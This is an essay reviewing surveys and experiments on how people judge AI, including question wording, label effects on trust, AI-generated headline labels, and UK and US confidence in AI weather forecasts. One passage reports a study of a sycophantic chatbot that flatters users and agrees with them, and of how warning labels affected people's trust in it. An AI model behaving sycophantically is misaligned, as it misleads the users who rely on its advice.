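These results depend on what the pollsters chose to call AI as well as on what respondents knew. A weather app in late 2024 might have shown a physics-based forecast with some statistical corrections, since ECMWF had not yet brought its AI model, AIFS, into regular service. Someone who knew exactly how that forecast worked could still have said it wasn't AI. The AI effect could lead long-time users of the app to give the same answer. The headline figures from Gallup and Samsung don't distinguish people who didn't know about the technology from people who wouldn't call it AI.

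Pew partly avoided this problem in February 2026 by describing the technology in the question. It told people with a doorbell that some models use AI to recognise a person or a package at the door, then asked whether theirs was one of them. Of this group, 27% said yes and 4% weren't sure. Their answers could still be wrong, but they were all answering about the same kind of product.

The same survey suggests that many people have a wider idea of AI than their first association implies. In it, 36% of adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, but only 16% used a chatbot that often. If both answers are accurate, at least a fifth of American adults count something besides chatbots as contact with AI.

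### What the headline polls measure

Polls rarely ask people which AI they are picturing, and their headline results can look contradictory. In a 2025 Ipsos survey, 42% of Americans agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", and 41% disagreed. In a Pew survey the same year, 50% said they were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned.

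Ipsos asked about products and services, which people can try, judge and often choose not to use. Pew asked about the increased use of AI in daily life, which may affect people whether they like it or not. Ipsos also asked for a judgment, while Pew asked about feelings and offered a middle option. The 38% who chose that option said they were equally concerned and excited, so more than 10% of Americans felt some excitement.

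Answers to Ipsos's other questions confirm that the wording matters. In the same survey, 64% of Americans said products and services using AI made them nervous, and 38% said such products excited them. Respondents could agree with both statements, so the figures don't match Pew's exactly, but both surveys found more worry than excitement. People can be nervous about a product and still think it does more good than harm, so we need not assume that Ipsos and Pew reached different publics.

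Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* reports what people had in mind when they answered such a question. On October 30, 2025, Second Raven put the Ipsos statement to a sample of 500 US adults matched to census figures, and an AI interviewer then asked them what they had pictured. Most had mainly pictured a generative tool, such as Gemini or ChatGPT. Other people had pictured medical tools, fitness trackers, the algorithms behind search engines or virtual assistants, and some had a more abstract or futuristic idea of AI.

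Second Raven also divided people by whether they mentioned effects on society, and concluded that this mattered more than which AI they pictured. Among those who spoke only about effects on individuals, such as saving time or finding information, 62% said that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks and 10% disagreed. Among the other 36% of the sample, who mentioned at least some effects on society, such as lost jobs, privacy or the concentration of gains in large companies, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

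The difference between the two groups is too large to be a sampling accident, even though the smaller group had only about 180 people. But Second Raven didn't assign people to think about society or about themselves, so those who already disliked AI may have been more likely to bring up jobs and surveillance when the interviewer asked them to explain their answer. Second Raven also doesn't report what percentage of people pictured each kind of AI, or how opinions differed between those kinds, so readers can't check whether the personal or societal view really mattered more.

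There are other reasons for caution. In Second Raven's sample, 50% agreed with the statement and 20% disagreed. Ipsos found twice as much disagreement, so this wasn't a close replication. Talking to an AI interviewer may also have made people think of chatbots. And Second Raven has an interest in finding that ordinary polls mislead, because it recommends AI-assisted interviews like its own as a remedy.

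Larger surveys support a weaker version of its conclusion. In February 2026, Pew asked the same 5,119 people how AI would affect society and them personally over the next 20 years. For society, 40% expected a negative impact and 16% a positive one. Respondents were less pessimistic about the impact on themselves, but more still expected it to be negative (31%) than positive (23%).

YouGov (2025), another polling company, asked 1,128 US adults in August 2025 about the benefits and drawbacks of AI "for society". 25% said the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, compared with the 42% who had agreed with Ipsos's statement about products and services. The difference may be because thinking about society makes people more negative, but it may also be because YouGov let people say that the benefits and drawbacks were about equal, which 20% did.

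| Poll | What people judged | Favourable | Unfavourable | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, spring 2025 | Benefits and drawbacks of products and services using AI | 42% | 41% | 17% |
| Second Raven, October 2025 | The same statement | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | Feelings about the increased use of AI in daily life | 10% | 50% | 38% equally concerned and excited |
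| YouGov, August 2025 | Benefits and drawbacks of AI for society | 25% | 36% | 20% about equal, 19% don't know |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | AI's impact on society over 20 years | 16% | 40% | 31% equally positive and negative, 13% not sure |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | AI's impact on the respondent over 20 years | 23% | 31% | 27% equally positive and negative, 19% not sure |

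None of the questions in this table specifies whether AI means a chatbot, a weather model or both, even though any row could be quoted as "what Americans think of AI". Chatbots are the most common first association, so many of the answers may well be mainly about them. That would not necessarily make the answers more negative. Most people in Second Raven's sample were thinking mainly of generative tools, yet far more of the sample agreed than disagreed that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Moreira and colleagues also found that people who saw AI merely as a tool for predictions were less hopeful than those who thought it could transform society.

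### Changes over time and a missing definition

If people's picture of AI changes, a poll can show a change of opinion even though nobody has changed their mind about any particular system. Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in summer 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, and was 52% in June 2026, when 9% were more excited.

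Nearly all of the increase in concern came within nine months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Perhaps people began to picture chatbots and liked them less than whatever they had pictured before, or they may have kept the same picture and heard more warnings. Pew didn't ask its open question about first associations until 2026, so there is no earlier result to compare it with. Among adults under 30, however, concern kept rising, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Most people of that age say they use chatbots, so using them doesn't reliably make people optimistic about AI.

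A change in Pew's wording can't explain the jump. In 2021, the question began with a definition of AI and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", according to the notes to Pew's June 2026 results (Pew Research Center, 2026). By December 2022, Pew had shortened the question to its present form, but the share who were more concerned had risen by only one percentage point. The large increase came later, while the wording stayed the same.

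Pew kept a one-sentence definition for longer in another question, which asked how much people had heard or read about AI. It told them that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", with recognising speech or pictures as examples. These examples suggest systems that identify things, rather than chatbots or weather models. In June 2025, with the definition, 47% said they had heard or read "a lot", compared with 48% in February 2026, after Pew dropped it.

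We can't tell from this near-identical result whether the definition made a difference, because eight months passed between the surveys and Pew questioned different samples. The share who had heard a lot had been rising, from 26% in December 2022 to 33% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. At that pace, it would have reached about 52% by February 2026. Growth may have slowed because most people had already heard about AI, or it may have continued while the loss of the definition lowered the figure by a few points.

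The question is also a poor test of a definition. Someone could answer "a lot" both times while thinking of speech recognition with the definition and ChatGPT without it. A better test would show the definition to a random half of the sample, then ask everyone what they were picturing and how they felt about it. Pew already splits its samples in half for other purposes. In June 2025, for example, it asked half of the respondents about AI in weather forecasting and the other half about AI in mental health support.

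## Do opinions change when the use is named or the word is changed?

Researchers can test whether people's opinions of AI depend on the job it would do or on the word itself. They can keep the word and name a use, as Pew did when it asked Americans about a role for AI in weather forecasting, mental health support and other areas. They can also keep the system and change the word, for example by calling the same shift-planning program "artificial intelligence" for some people and "a computer program" for others. A change in opinion caused by the word alone is a label effect. If a survey finds that people welcome AI in weather forecasting, we still don't know whether they would welcome it more, or less, under another name.

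### One word, many uses

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam et al., 2025) reports the results of a June 2025 Pew survey that asked how large a role AI should play in various areas of society.

| Use of AI | What Americans said | Likely kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 74% want at least a small role for AI | Predictive |
| Searching for financial crimes | 70% want at least a small role | Predictive |
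| Searching for fraud in government benefits claims | 70% want at least a small role | Predictive |
| Developing new medicines | 66% want at least a small role | Either |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 61% want at least a small role | Predictive |
| Providing mental health support | 46% want at least a small role | Generative |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | About two-thirds want no role | Predictive |
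| Advising people about their faith in God | 73% want no role | Generative |

The last column, which is not from Pew, classifies each system by what people would mainly use it for. Medicines could fit either category, since laboratories use some models to predict how a molecule will behave and others to propose new molecules.

No more than about a third of Americans wanted AI to play a big role in any of these areas, so the 74% who accepted it for weather forecasting include many who would allow it only a small role.

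Most Americans reject some uses of both generative and predictive AI. Two of the three least popular uses, mental health support and advice on faith, would probably involve a generative system such as a chatbot. Judging whether two people could fall in love is a prediction, which a program could make from facts about them with logistic regression, the same method meteorologists have used to predict hail. Most Americans reject this use too, by almost as large a majority as they reject AI in religion.

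High stakes don't explain the pattern either. Most Americans accept some role for AI in identifying suspects, even though a mistaken identification can send an innocent person to prison, while a bad date usually does little lasting harm.

Intimacy fits the answers better. Love, faith and mental health are the most personal matters on the list, and they have the lowest support. Kennedy and colleagues draw a similar contrast between personal matters and tasks that need heavy data analysis. But those two groups of tasks also differ in other ways. Weather forecasting and fraud detection rely on large collections of records, and people already expect experts to use computers for them. Some respondents may also doubt that any program can predict love, which is a different objection from finding the attempt intrusive. Pew asked whether AI should play a role, not how well it would do the job, so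 its figures can't separate these reasons.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) had 397 people, 78% of them in the UK, rate how well automated systems do thirteen tasks compared with humans. A score of 1 meant worse than a human, 3 meant as good and 5 meant better. Systems called "artificial intelligence" had estimated scores of about 3.8 for predicting the weather, 3.7 for identifying faces and 3.6 for predicting the spread of infectious diseases, but only 2.1 for evaluating job interviews and 1.9 for diagnosing mental illness.

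This largely British sample put weather near the top and mental health at the bottom, as Americans did when Pew asked about acceptance. People seem readier to trust a machine to measure something than to judge a person, which may help to explain the pattern. Evaluating X-rays and MRI scans scored 3.1, while making a medical diagnosis scored 2.6, although a mistake in either can be serious. Predicting whether an offender will commit another crime also scored about 2.6, below the human level, even though courts can later check the prediction against their records. Matchmaking and advice on faith fit this explanation too. It is still a guess, because the researchers chose familiar tasks and did not vary one feature at a time.

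*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes, reports that people tend to support AI where it seems to add to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and to be more sceptical where it seems to replace human judgement or threaten civil liberties, as in surveillance. Pew's 61% for identifying suspects may not contradict this pattern, because Pew asked only about a "role". Someone could accept a program that gives a detective a list of names but object to one that decides whom to arrest.

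Of the 251 studies in the review, 99 dealt with AI in general and only 16 with generative AI specifically. About one in eight used a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly give people different versions of a question.

Pew's list shows that opinions differ between uses, but it can't show how much naming a use changes opinions, because there is no matching question that leaves the use out. The finding that half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI can't serve as the comparison, because it comes from a question about feelings, not about what role AI should have. A pollster could measure the effect by asking a random half of the sample whether AI should play a role "in society" and the other half whether it should play a role in weather forecasting.

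### One system, many words

The ratings of the thirteen tasks were part of a larger project by Langer and colleagues on whether the terms researchers use for automated systems influence study results. They collected ten terms from earlier research: algorithm, artificial intelligence, automated system, computer, computer program, decision support system, machine learning, robot, sophisticated statistical model and technical system. Each of the 397 participants saw only one term, with no description of any system, and rated what it stood for on six properties, each from 1 to 5.

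People rated the terms quite differently. "Artificial intelligence" averaged highest for human-like qualities such as intentions and beliefs (2.39, compared with 1.76 for "computer program"). It also scored 4.01 for competence, compared with 3.44 for "sophisticated statistical model". But people found it less familiar (2.98) than "computer program" (3.80) or "computer" (4.34). The choice of term accounted for 44% of the variation in ratings of familiarity, 36% for tangibility, 18% for competence and 11% for complexity.

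People found "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" about equally complex, controllable and familiar. They thought machine learning was less competent (3.69), less human-like (2.09) and harder to picture.

These ratings show what people associate with each word, but they are not strictly label effects, because people were not rating the same system under different names. Someone may rate a robot as more tangible than an algorithm simply because the two words mean different things.

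The term made no significant difference to how well people thought a system would do the thirteen tasks. Averaged over all the tasks, ratings for the best and worst terms differed by less than 0.2 points, while ratings for the best and worst tasks differed by about 1.8. Langer and colleagues suggest that comparing a system with a human may have led people to treat every term as "not a human". Averaging could also have hidden effects, since a term that raised ratings for one task and lowered them for another would appear to have made no difference.

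In the next experiment, another 622 people, again mostly in the UK, each read one of two short stories about an employee called Chris. In one, a system at a factory assigns Chris a machine part to check, using data on how often parts have worn out. In the other, a system at a call centre evaluates Chris's performance from the content and tone of recorded calls. Both stories said that the system decides without human intervention. Each story described the same system under different names, except in one version where a human manager made the decision instead.

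Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how much they trusted the system to make a good decision. They also answered seven questions about procedural justice, such as whether the procedure was free of bias and whether Chris could appeal. Each combination of story and word had 40 to 48 participants. The table gives the average ratings.

| Word for the decision-maker | Evaluating Chris: fairness | Evaluating Chris: trust | Assigning work: fairness | Assigning work: trust |
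|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Human manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |

When the system evaluated Chris, people rated it lowest when it was called "artificial intelligence". They rated an "algorithm" and a "sophisticated statistical model" significantly higher for both fairness and trust. They also trusted a "robot" more, but did not rate it significantly fairer. The differences for "automated system" and "computer program" were small enough to be due to chance. The choice of word did not significantly change ratings of procedural justice.

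Langer and colleagues describe the higher ratings as overall results, but their calculations show them only for the evaluation of Chris. When the system assigned work, every word's average was within about a third of a point of the average for "artificial intelligence", and "sophisticated statistical model" fell from the highest ratings among the systems to the lowest. These results therefore don't support a single ranking of the words by acceptability for every purpose.

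The experiment varied both the task and the word, and changing the task affected trust about twice as much as the most effective change of word. Average trust in "artificial intelligence" was about 2.5 points higher when it assigned work than when it evaluated Chris. Changing the word in the evaluation story raised trust by at most 1.2 points.

People in the earlier group thought "artificial intelligence" more competent than a "sophisticated statistical model", yet people in the later group trusted it less to evaluate an employee. Perhaps they disliked the idea of something capable and rather human-like judging the employee, while a statistical model sounded like a tool that calculates. The experiments don't test this explanation, and the two sets of ratings came from different people.

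Some of the word effects are also less certain than others. The best-performing phrase may have done well partly because "sophisticated" is a compliment as well as a description. The results for "algorithm" and "robot" were statistically significant at the usual 5% level but not at the stricter 1% level. Because five terms were each compared with "artificial intelligence" on three measures, one of those results could easily be due to chance.

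Langer and colleagues tentatively explain why words mattered more in the evaluation story. People who object to automating a task may look for clues about what they are dealing with, and the system's name may be the only clue they have. Those who already accept automation for the task may pay little attention to the name. If so, telling people how the system works or how often it is right should weaken the effect, which the researchers suggest testing in future studies.

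Even modest word effects can change a study's conclusion. Langer and colleagues took the two stories from an experiment by Min Kyung Lee, who found that people trusted an algorithm about as much as a human manager to assign work. The new experiment found the same when the system was called a "computer program" or a "robot". But people trusted it significantly less than the manager when it was called any of the other four terms, which included "artificial intelligence" and Lee's original term, "algorithm".

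### "AI" on products and headlines

Langer's group collected its data during the COVID-19 pandemic, before ChatGPT. Later experiments have mostly tested the word in places where people now see it, such as shop descriptions and news feeds.

Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and colleagues ran six experiments on descriptions of goods and services. The university's press release, *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024), describes one in which participants read about a smart television in descriptions that were identical except that one included the term "artificial intelligence". People who saw the term were less inclined to buy the television, and the same happened for the other products and services. The effect was stronger for products that people considered risky.

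Cicek attributes the drop to lower emotional trust, roughly how comfortable people feel relying on a product. Participants who saw the term reported less emotional trust, and those who reported less were less willing to buy. This explanation is less certain than the drop itself. The researchers randomly assigned the word but not the level of trust, so something else could have lowered both trust and willingness to buy.

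Accounts differ on what the comparison group read. The university says the term was left out in the television experiment. But Dogan Gursoy, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg (2024), for the *Fortune* article *‘Why do I need AI in my coffee maker?’*, that they compared "AI" with "high tech" and that purchase intentions were lower with "AI" every time. If the comparison group read "high tech", part of the difference may come from the appeal of that phrase rather than a dislike of AI. Rogelberg also reports about 200 participants and the university more than 1,000, though the smaller figure may refer to a single experiment.

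Adding a word to a product description can also give buyers new information. "Algorithm" and "artificial intelligence" were alternative names for the system that evaluated Chris, whereas an "AI-powered" coffee maker appears to have a feature that an ordinary one lacks. A buyer may reasonably wonder whether it will collect data, cost more to repair or do anything useful. Gursoy says many people ask why they would need AI in a refrigerator or a vacuum cleaner. So people who were less interested in the product might have been objecting to the implied feature. The experiments also measured what people said they would buy, not what they bought.

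Researchers have used experiments on news headlines to look more closely at what people infer from a label. For *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed 1,976 Americans 16 headlines in the style of Facebook posts, half of them true and half false. Some participants saw the original version of a headline, written by a person, and others saw ChatGPT's version of the same story. Half of the participants rated how accurate the claims were, and the other half rated how likely they were to share them, on scales from 1 to 6.

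Labelling ChatGPT's headlines as generated by artificial intelligence lowered their ratings by an average of 0.17 points. The researchers also wrongly put the label on some headlines that people had written, and those ratings fell by a similar amount, between 0.12 and 0.20 points depending on the comparison. The text was the same with and without the label, so the label itself caused the drop. Ratings fell as much for true headlines as for false ones. Without any labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the originals, so the quality of the writing doesn't explain the lower ratings.

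But the effect was small. Labeling false headlines "false" lowered the ratings by 0.56 points, about three times as much as the "AI-generated" label did. People did not take "AI-generated" to mean "untrue", and the labels did not make them trust the news less in general.

Altay and Gilardi then asked what people took the label to mean. In March 2024 they recruited about 3,000 people in the US and the UK and showed them ten headlines. Some participants saw no labels and some saw labels without an explanation. The rest first read one of three definitions of "AI-generated":

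- A journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style.
- A journalist chose the topic and supplied the sources, and AI wrote a first draft.
- AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article.

Labels without an explanation lowered the ratings by about 0.1 points, and labels that meant AI had done everything lowered them by nearly as much. When participants had read that AI only polished the text or wrote a first draft, the labels had no detectable effect. People who got no definition also tended to agree, when asked afterwards, that an "AI-generated" headline means AI wrote the whole article. Part of the apparent dislike of the word therefore comes from a belief that no journalist worked on the article, and a sentence of explanation was enough to change that belief.

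The conditions of the experiment probably favoured this result. The researchers asked participants what was in the definition and then repeated it, while a person scrolling through a news feed might never read an explanation. Participants also learned from the definitions about the work a journalist had done, not just what a word meant, and that is a sensible reason to trust an article more.

### Later tests of AI labels

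Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that labels affect what people think of a text more than what they do with it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which a large, nationally representative sample of UK adults read about a policy. An AI label made the content seem less accurate, as it had in Altay and Gilardi's experiments, but had limited effects on interest in the policy, support for it or general concern about misinformation. The study is useful because it sampled the population at random, whereas Altay and Gilardi and Langer's group relied on people who sign up for paid studies.

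*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) similarly found, in a US experiment with 1,601 people, that telling people a message about public policy came from AI did not make it less persuasive. People can apparently rate a text lower because AI wrote it and still find its argument convincing.

A plain AI label may make no difference when people talk with a chatbot. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a sycophantic system, one that tended to flatter users and agree with them. Participants saw no label, a basic statement that the system was AI, or one of two more explicit warnings, about sycophancy or about its impact on users. The basic statement didn't significantly change any of the perceptions measured, and the differences were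 all smaller than 0.08 standard deviations. Both explicit warnings reduced trust in the system's morality by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people slightly less likely to want to return to it, but they had little effect on how far people followed its advice.

The basic label may have failed because it told people nothing new. Anyone chatting with such a system in 2026 probably assumes that it is AI, while someone reading a headline assumes that a person wrote it. Altay and Gilardi's comparison with earlier studies supports the point about headlines, because an AI label had about the same effect whether the other headlines carried a "human" label or none. An AI label should matter most where people don't expect AI, and its effect could fade as they come to expect it everywhere.

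### "Generative AI" against "machine learning"

None of these experiments compares "machine learning" with "generative AI", the two labels at the centre of many arguments about AI. If people approve of the first and disapprove of the second, we don't know whether they would still do so when both labels describe the same system. Several studies come close to testing this.

The largest study, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions* (Collins and Jones, 2023), collected 18,758 answers to one-question surveys between July 2020 and April 2021, before ChatGPT's release. It asked how far people trusted those in charge of American companies, police precincts, hospitals or government agencies to do what is best for society. Some questions mentioned only the institution, while others added that it used a particular tool, such as artificial intelligence systems, machine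 learning algorithms, smartphone apps or mindfulness training.

On a 7-point scale, average trust in police precincts was 4.53 when the question mentioned no tool and 3.73 when it mentioned artificial intelligence. Trust in companies fell by 0.42 points, and trust in hospitals fell by less. Trust usually fell notably more when the question mentioned AI than when it mentioned another tool, including machine learning. However, mentioning AI slightly increased trust in government agencies. Collins and Jones call this puzzling and suggest that Americans may trust their government even less than they trust AI.

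This suggests that "machine learning" was already the safer phrase in 2020, at least for some institutions. But respondents weren't told how the police or the companies used their tools. They might have pictured face recognition on hearing "artificial intelligence" and a spreadsheet of crime statistics on hearing "machine learning". Changing the word may therefore have changed the use they imagined, and the survey can't show how much of the lost trust was due to that and how much to the word itself.

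More recent research compares "algorithm" with "chatbot", the word that people now associate most with AI. For *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026) first asked 115 people whether they would prefer advice from a human or from a system with one of several names. The tasks were predicting share prices and measuring romantic attraction. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 568 people to a name and a task, and measured how far the advice changed their answers.

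Their measure, called the weight of advice, is the change in a person's answer divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone predicts that a share will cost $100, reads advice that it will cost $140, and changes the prediction to $120. The weight given to the advice is 20/40, or 0.5. It would be 0 if the person ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it completely.

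People preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot" and followed its advice more, both for share prices and for romantic attraction. The word changed people's answers as well as their opinions, which goes further than Langer and colleagues' results. Of these studies, this one also comes closest to comparing a predictive label with a generative one, but a chatbot is a program that people talk to, and not everything generative is one. People may also have had good reason to listen to the chatbot less. If they believed that developers build chatbots for conversation and other programs for predicting prices, the word gave them some evidence, however weak, about the quality of the advice.

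*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports that people trusted the same information less when it came from a generative search engine than from a traditional one. Generative search usually presents a written answer instead of a list of links, so people could have been reacting to the format, or to the difficulty of checking a source, as well as to the idea that AI produced the answer.

The word "learning" has had a more favourable effect. Across five studies with 1,167 people, *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found that participants used an algorithm more for a financial or healthcare task when it had a "learning" label. Participants' pay depended partly on their choices or results, so ignoring good advice could cost them money. However, the label was meant to emphasise that the algorithm's predictions become more precise over time, which is a claim about performance. The studies therefore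 don't show whether people would prefer the phrase "machine learning" if they knew that two systems were equally accurate.

A direct test would need a system that can truthfully be called both "machine learning" and "generative AI". GenCast is a good candidate, since it is a machine-learning model for forecasting the weather and its developers also describe it as generative AI. Researchers could give everyone the same account of what it does and how often its forecasts are right, and randomly vary whether they call it "machine learning", "generative AI" or simply "AI". They would also need to ask what people pictured. If those who read "generative AI" imagined a chatbot that makes up forecasts, a lower rating would reflect a mistake about the system, and a better description might correct it. The word itself would be the cause if people understood the system equally well under every name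 but still trusted it less under one.

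## Do people trust a hazard forecast that is called AI?

A storm warning protects people only if they act on it, so weather services that plan to use more AI need to know whether the public would rely on a forecast labelled that way. The Met Office asked more than 6,000 UK adults about this and announced the results in August 2026. About twice as many people said they would be confident using a physics-based forecast as said the same of an AI one. Respondents were comparing forecasts they already use with forecasts the public doesn't yet routinely get, rather than the same forecast under two names, so the difference isn't purely an effect of the label.

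### The Met Office survey

Edward Pope, a scientist at the Met Office, led the study, which appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence for the Earth Systems*. According to the Met Office news release *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods*, respondents rated how confident they would be using a forecast for everyday and high-stakes decisions, and how accurate they thought forecasts were for daily and severe weather. They gave these ratings for both existing physics-based forecasts and AI-generated forecasts that they might get in the future.

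About 80% said they would be confident making decisions with physics-based forecasts, and about 40% said the same of AI forecasts. About 78% thought physics-based forecasts were accurate, while about 45% expected AI forecasts to be. Meteorological Technology International, a trade magazine, gave the same figures on 24 August. But *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather*, an article on the technology news site TechRadar, reports higher figures, with 87.7% of people feeling confident about physics-based forecasts and 49.4% about machine-learning ones.

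TechRadar doesn't say which question these figures answer. They might cover only everyday decisions, while the Met Office's 80% and 40% average everyday and high-stakes decisions. In that case, about 72% and 31% of people would have been confident when the stakes were high. This is a guess, and the Met Office's wording suggests that the figures were close to 80% and 40% for both kinds of decision. Leaving out people who answered "don't know" probably doesn't explain the difference either. It could raise the AI figure from 40% to about 50%, but it would hardly change the physics-based one, because almost everyone had an opinion about those forecasts. The gap between the two kinds of forecast is similar in both sources, at 38 points for TechRadar and 40 for the Met Office.

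| Answer | Physics-based forecasts | AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Confident using them for decisions (Met Office) | About 80% | About 40% |
| Think they are or would be accurate (Met Office) | About 78% | About 45% |
| Don't know how accurate they are or would be (Met Office) | Under 1% | About 20% |
| Confident, question not specified (TechRadar) | 87.7% | 49.4% |
| Very confident, question not specified (TechRadar) | 30% | 11% |

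The Met Office's longer blog article, *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*, reports the "don't know" answers. Among people who gave an opinion, roughly 56% expected AI forecasts to be accurate and 79% thought physics-based ones were, so the gap in perceived accuracy is about 23 points instead of 33. TechRadar's headline, that most people won't trust an AI forecast, goes too far. Only about 35% of all respondents rated AI forecasts lower than "accurate", and many others hadn't made up their minds.

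### Why people might prefer the forecast they know

Some people object to AI whatever it is used for. Bitterman's *Preliminary analysis of AI quesions from WW25* reports on a survey that asked about 1,240 people whether they would support using AI for weather tasks. About 30 of those who opposed it gave the reason "I do not trust AI", which doesn't mention the weather. Kirstine Dale, the Met Office's chief AI officer, has met the same feeling. She begins *The AI dilemma* (Met Office, 2026) by recalling that someone had described AI to her as "soul-sucking".

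People with this attitude may be thinking of chatbots, as many Americans were when Pew asked for their first association with AI. If the Met Office's respondents imagined a chatbot making up a weather forecast, many would understandably have had little confidence in it.

But earlier evidence suggests that the label alone does little to reduce trust in forecasts. Langer and colleagues' mostly British participants thought AI was better than a human at predicting the weather, and the term used made no significant difference to how well they thought systems do such tasks. However, those participants were comparing machines with people, before ChatGPT was released. They might have answered differently if asked to compare AI with the forecast on their phone.

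Pope's preferred explanation for the gap is that people lack experience with AI forecasts. He calls their attitude "rational scepticism", because they have had decades to judge physics-based forecasts but have no direct evidence about AI ones. The Met Office issued its first operational forecast from a computer simulation on 2 November 1965, so most respondents have received such forecasts all their lives. In Bitterman's survey, about 50 people with mixed opinions wrote that they didn't know enough about AI, and about two-thirds of respondents were at most slightly familiar with its use in weather forecasting.

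Pope had already worked on a mathematical version of this idea. *Quantifying how user-interaction can modify the perception of the value* (2017) calculates how the value people see in a forecasting service changes with their belief in its accuracy. It uses Bayesian decision theory, a method for updating beliefs with new evidence and choosing the best action given those beliefs.

People's beliefs about how often AI warnings come true can affect whether they act on them. Suppose a market trader can pay £100 to move her goods indoors, and a storm would otherwise do £400 of damage. Moving them makes sense if she thinks the chance of a storm is above 100/400, or 25%. She will move them if she believes that 60% of storm warnings come true, but not if she believes that only 20% of AI warnings do. In the second case, she gains nothing from the AI warning, even if 60% of AI warnings do come true.

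Experience could change her mind. Suppose she holds her belief about AI warnings as firmly as if she had seen ten and two had come true. She then sees 20 more, and 12 come true. Her new estimate is (2 + 12)/(10 + 20), or about 47%, so she will act on the next one. A trader who rejects AI on principle might ignore all 20 warnings. If inexperience explains the Met Office's result, the gap should shrink as people see AI forecasts succeed, but a dislike of AI itself could last much longer. The Met Office plans to repeat the survey, which will give some evidence on this.

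Respondents were also comparing a real service with a hypothetical one. Fewer than 1% said they didn't know how accurate physics-based forecasts are, although few people could describe the equations behind them, so they were presumably rating the forecasts they see every day rather than the method. They had to imagine who would issue AI forecasts, how carefully anyone would test them and whether a meteorologist would look at them first. People might be almost as wary of a physics-based system that the Met Office hadn't released yet.

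Trust in an AI forecast could depend a good deal on what people think meteorologists still do. One opponent in Bitterman's survey wanted the weather to be in the hands of "trusted experts not artificial intelligence", and seemed to assume that a forecast couldn't involve both. Altay and Gilardi found that people made a similar assumption about news, taking "AI-generated" to mean that no journalist had written the article. The Met Office says that its meteorologists will continue to adjust forecasts, and that it runs every upgrade alongside the existing system before it goes live. Someone who didn't know this could reasonably trust an AI forecast less than someone who did.

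The survey can't separate these explanations, because the two kinds of forecast differed in name, in how much experience people had with them and in whether they existed yet. Researchers would need to change only the name to isolate its effect. They could find out how much novelty matters by asking about a planned physics-based model as well as a planned AI one.

The Met Office has long used machine learning in its forecasting process, though it doesn't issue forecasts from AI models alone. The 80% in the survey who were confident in physics-based forecasts were therefore expressing confidence in a service that already depends partly on machine learning. Future forecasts will probably mix machine learning and physics-based methods more thoroughly. Shipway, Bain and colleagues (2026), all at the Met Office, set out a typology of ways to blend the two kinds of model. Neither "physics-based"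 nor "AI" will fully describe a blended forecast, and people who receive one won't be able to judge the two methods separately from their own experience.

### Accepting a role for AI

The British results are compatible with Pew's finding that 74% of Americans accept AI in weather forecasting, because someone could welcome AI as an assistant and still not rely on a forecast it produced. Pew counted everyone who wanted AI to play at least a small role, which could mean helping a meteorologist sort through satellite images. The Met Office asked whether people would base decisions on the forecast itself.

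Pew also didn't ask respondents to compare AI with anything. Someone who thinks AI forecasts would be fairly good, but that existing ones are better, would count as a supporter in Pew's survey and might add to the gap in the Met Office's. The surveys took place in different countries, at least about a year apart, so their questions may not explain all of the difference.

In Bitterman's survey, one person with a mixed opinion generally thought AI would be good for the task, but wanted much more testing before it issued warnings and expert review of each warning before its release. Another wrote that AI is fast, "but weather isn't just data-it's context". Supporters expected AI to process large amounts of historical data, update forecasts when the wind changed suddenly, and save them from consulting several sources.

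### What professional forecasters think

Meteorologists know far more than the public about how computer models perform, so their opinions offer a partial test of whether inexperience explains the gap. *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* reports structured interviews with 29 forecasters at the US National Weather Service between October 2021 and July 2023. They had several worries, which McGovern (2025) lists in slides for a talk at ECMWF:

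- AI might miss extreme or rare events, because its training data contain so few of them.
- Forecasters might rely on it in situations for which nobody had trained it.
- They had little hands-on experience with it.
- Some might find its workings too obscure to feel confident using it.
- It might replace forecasters or remove them from the process.

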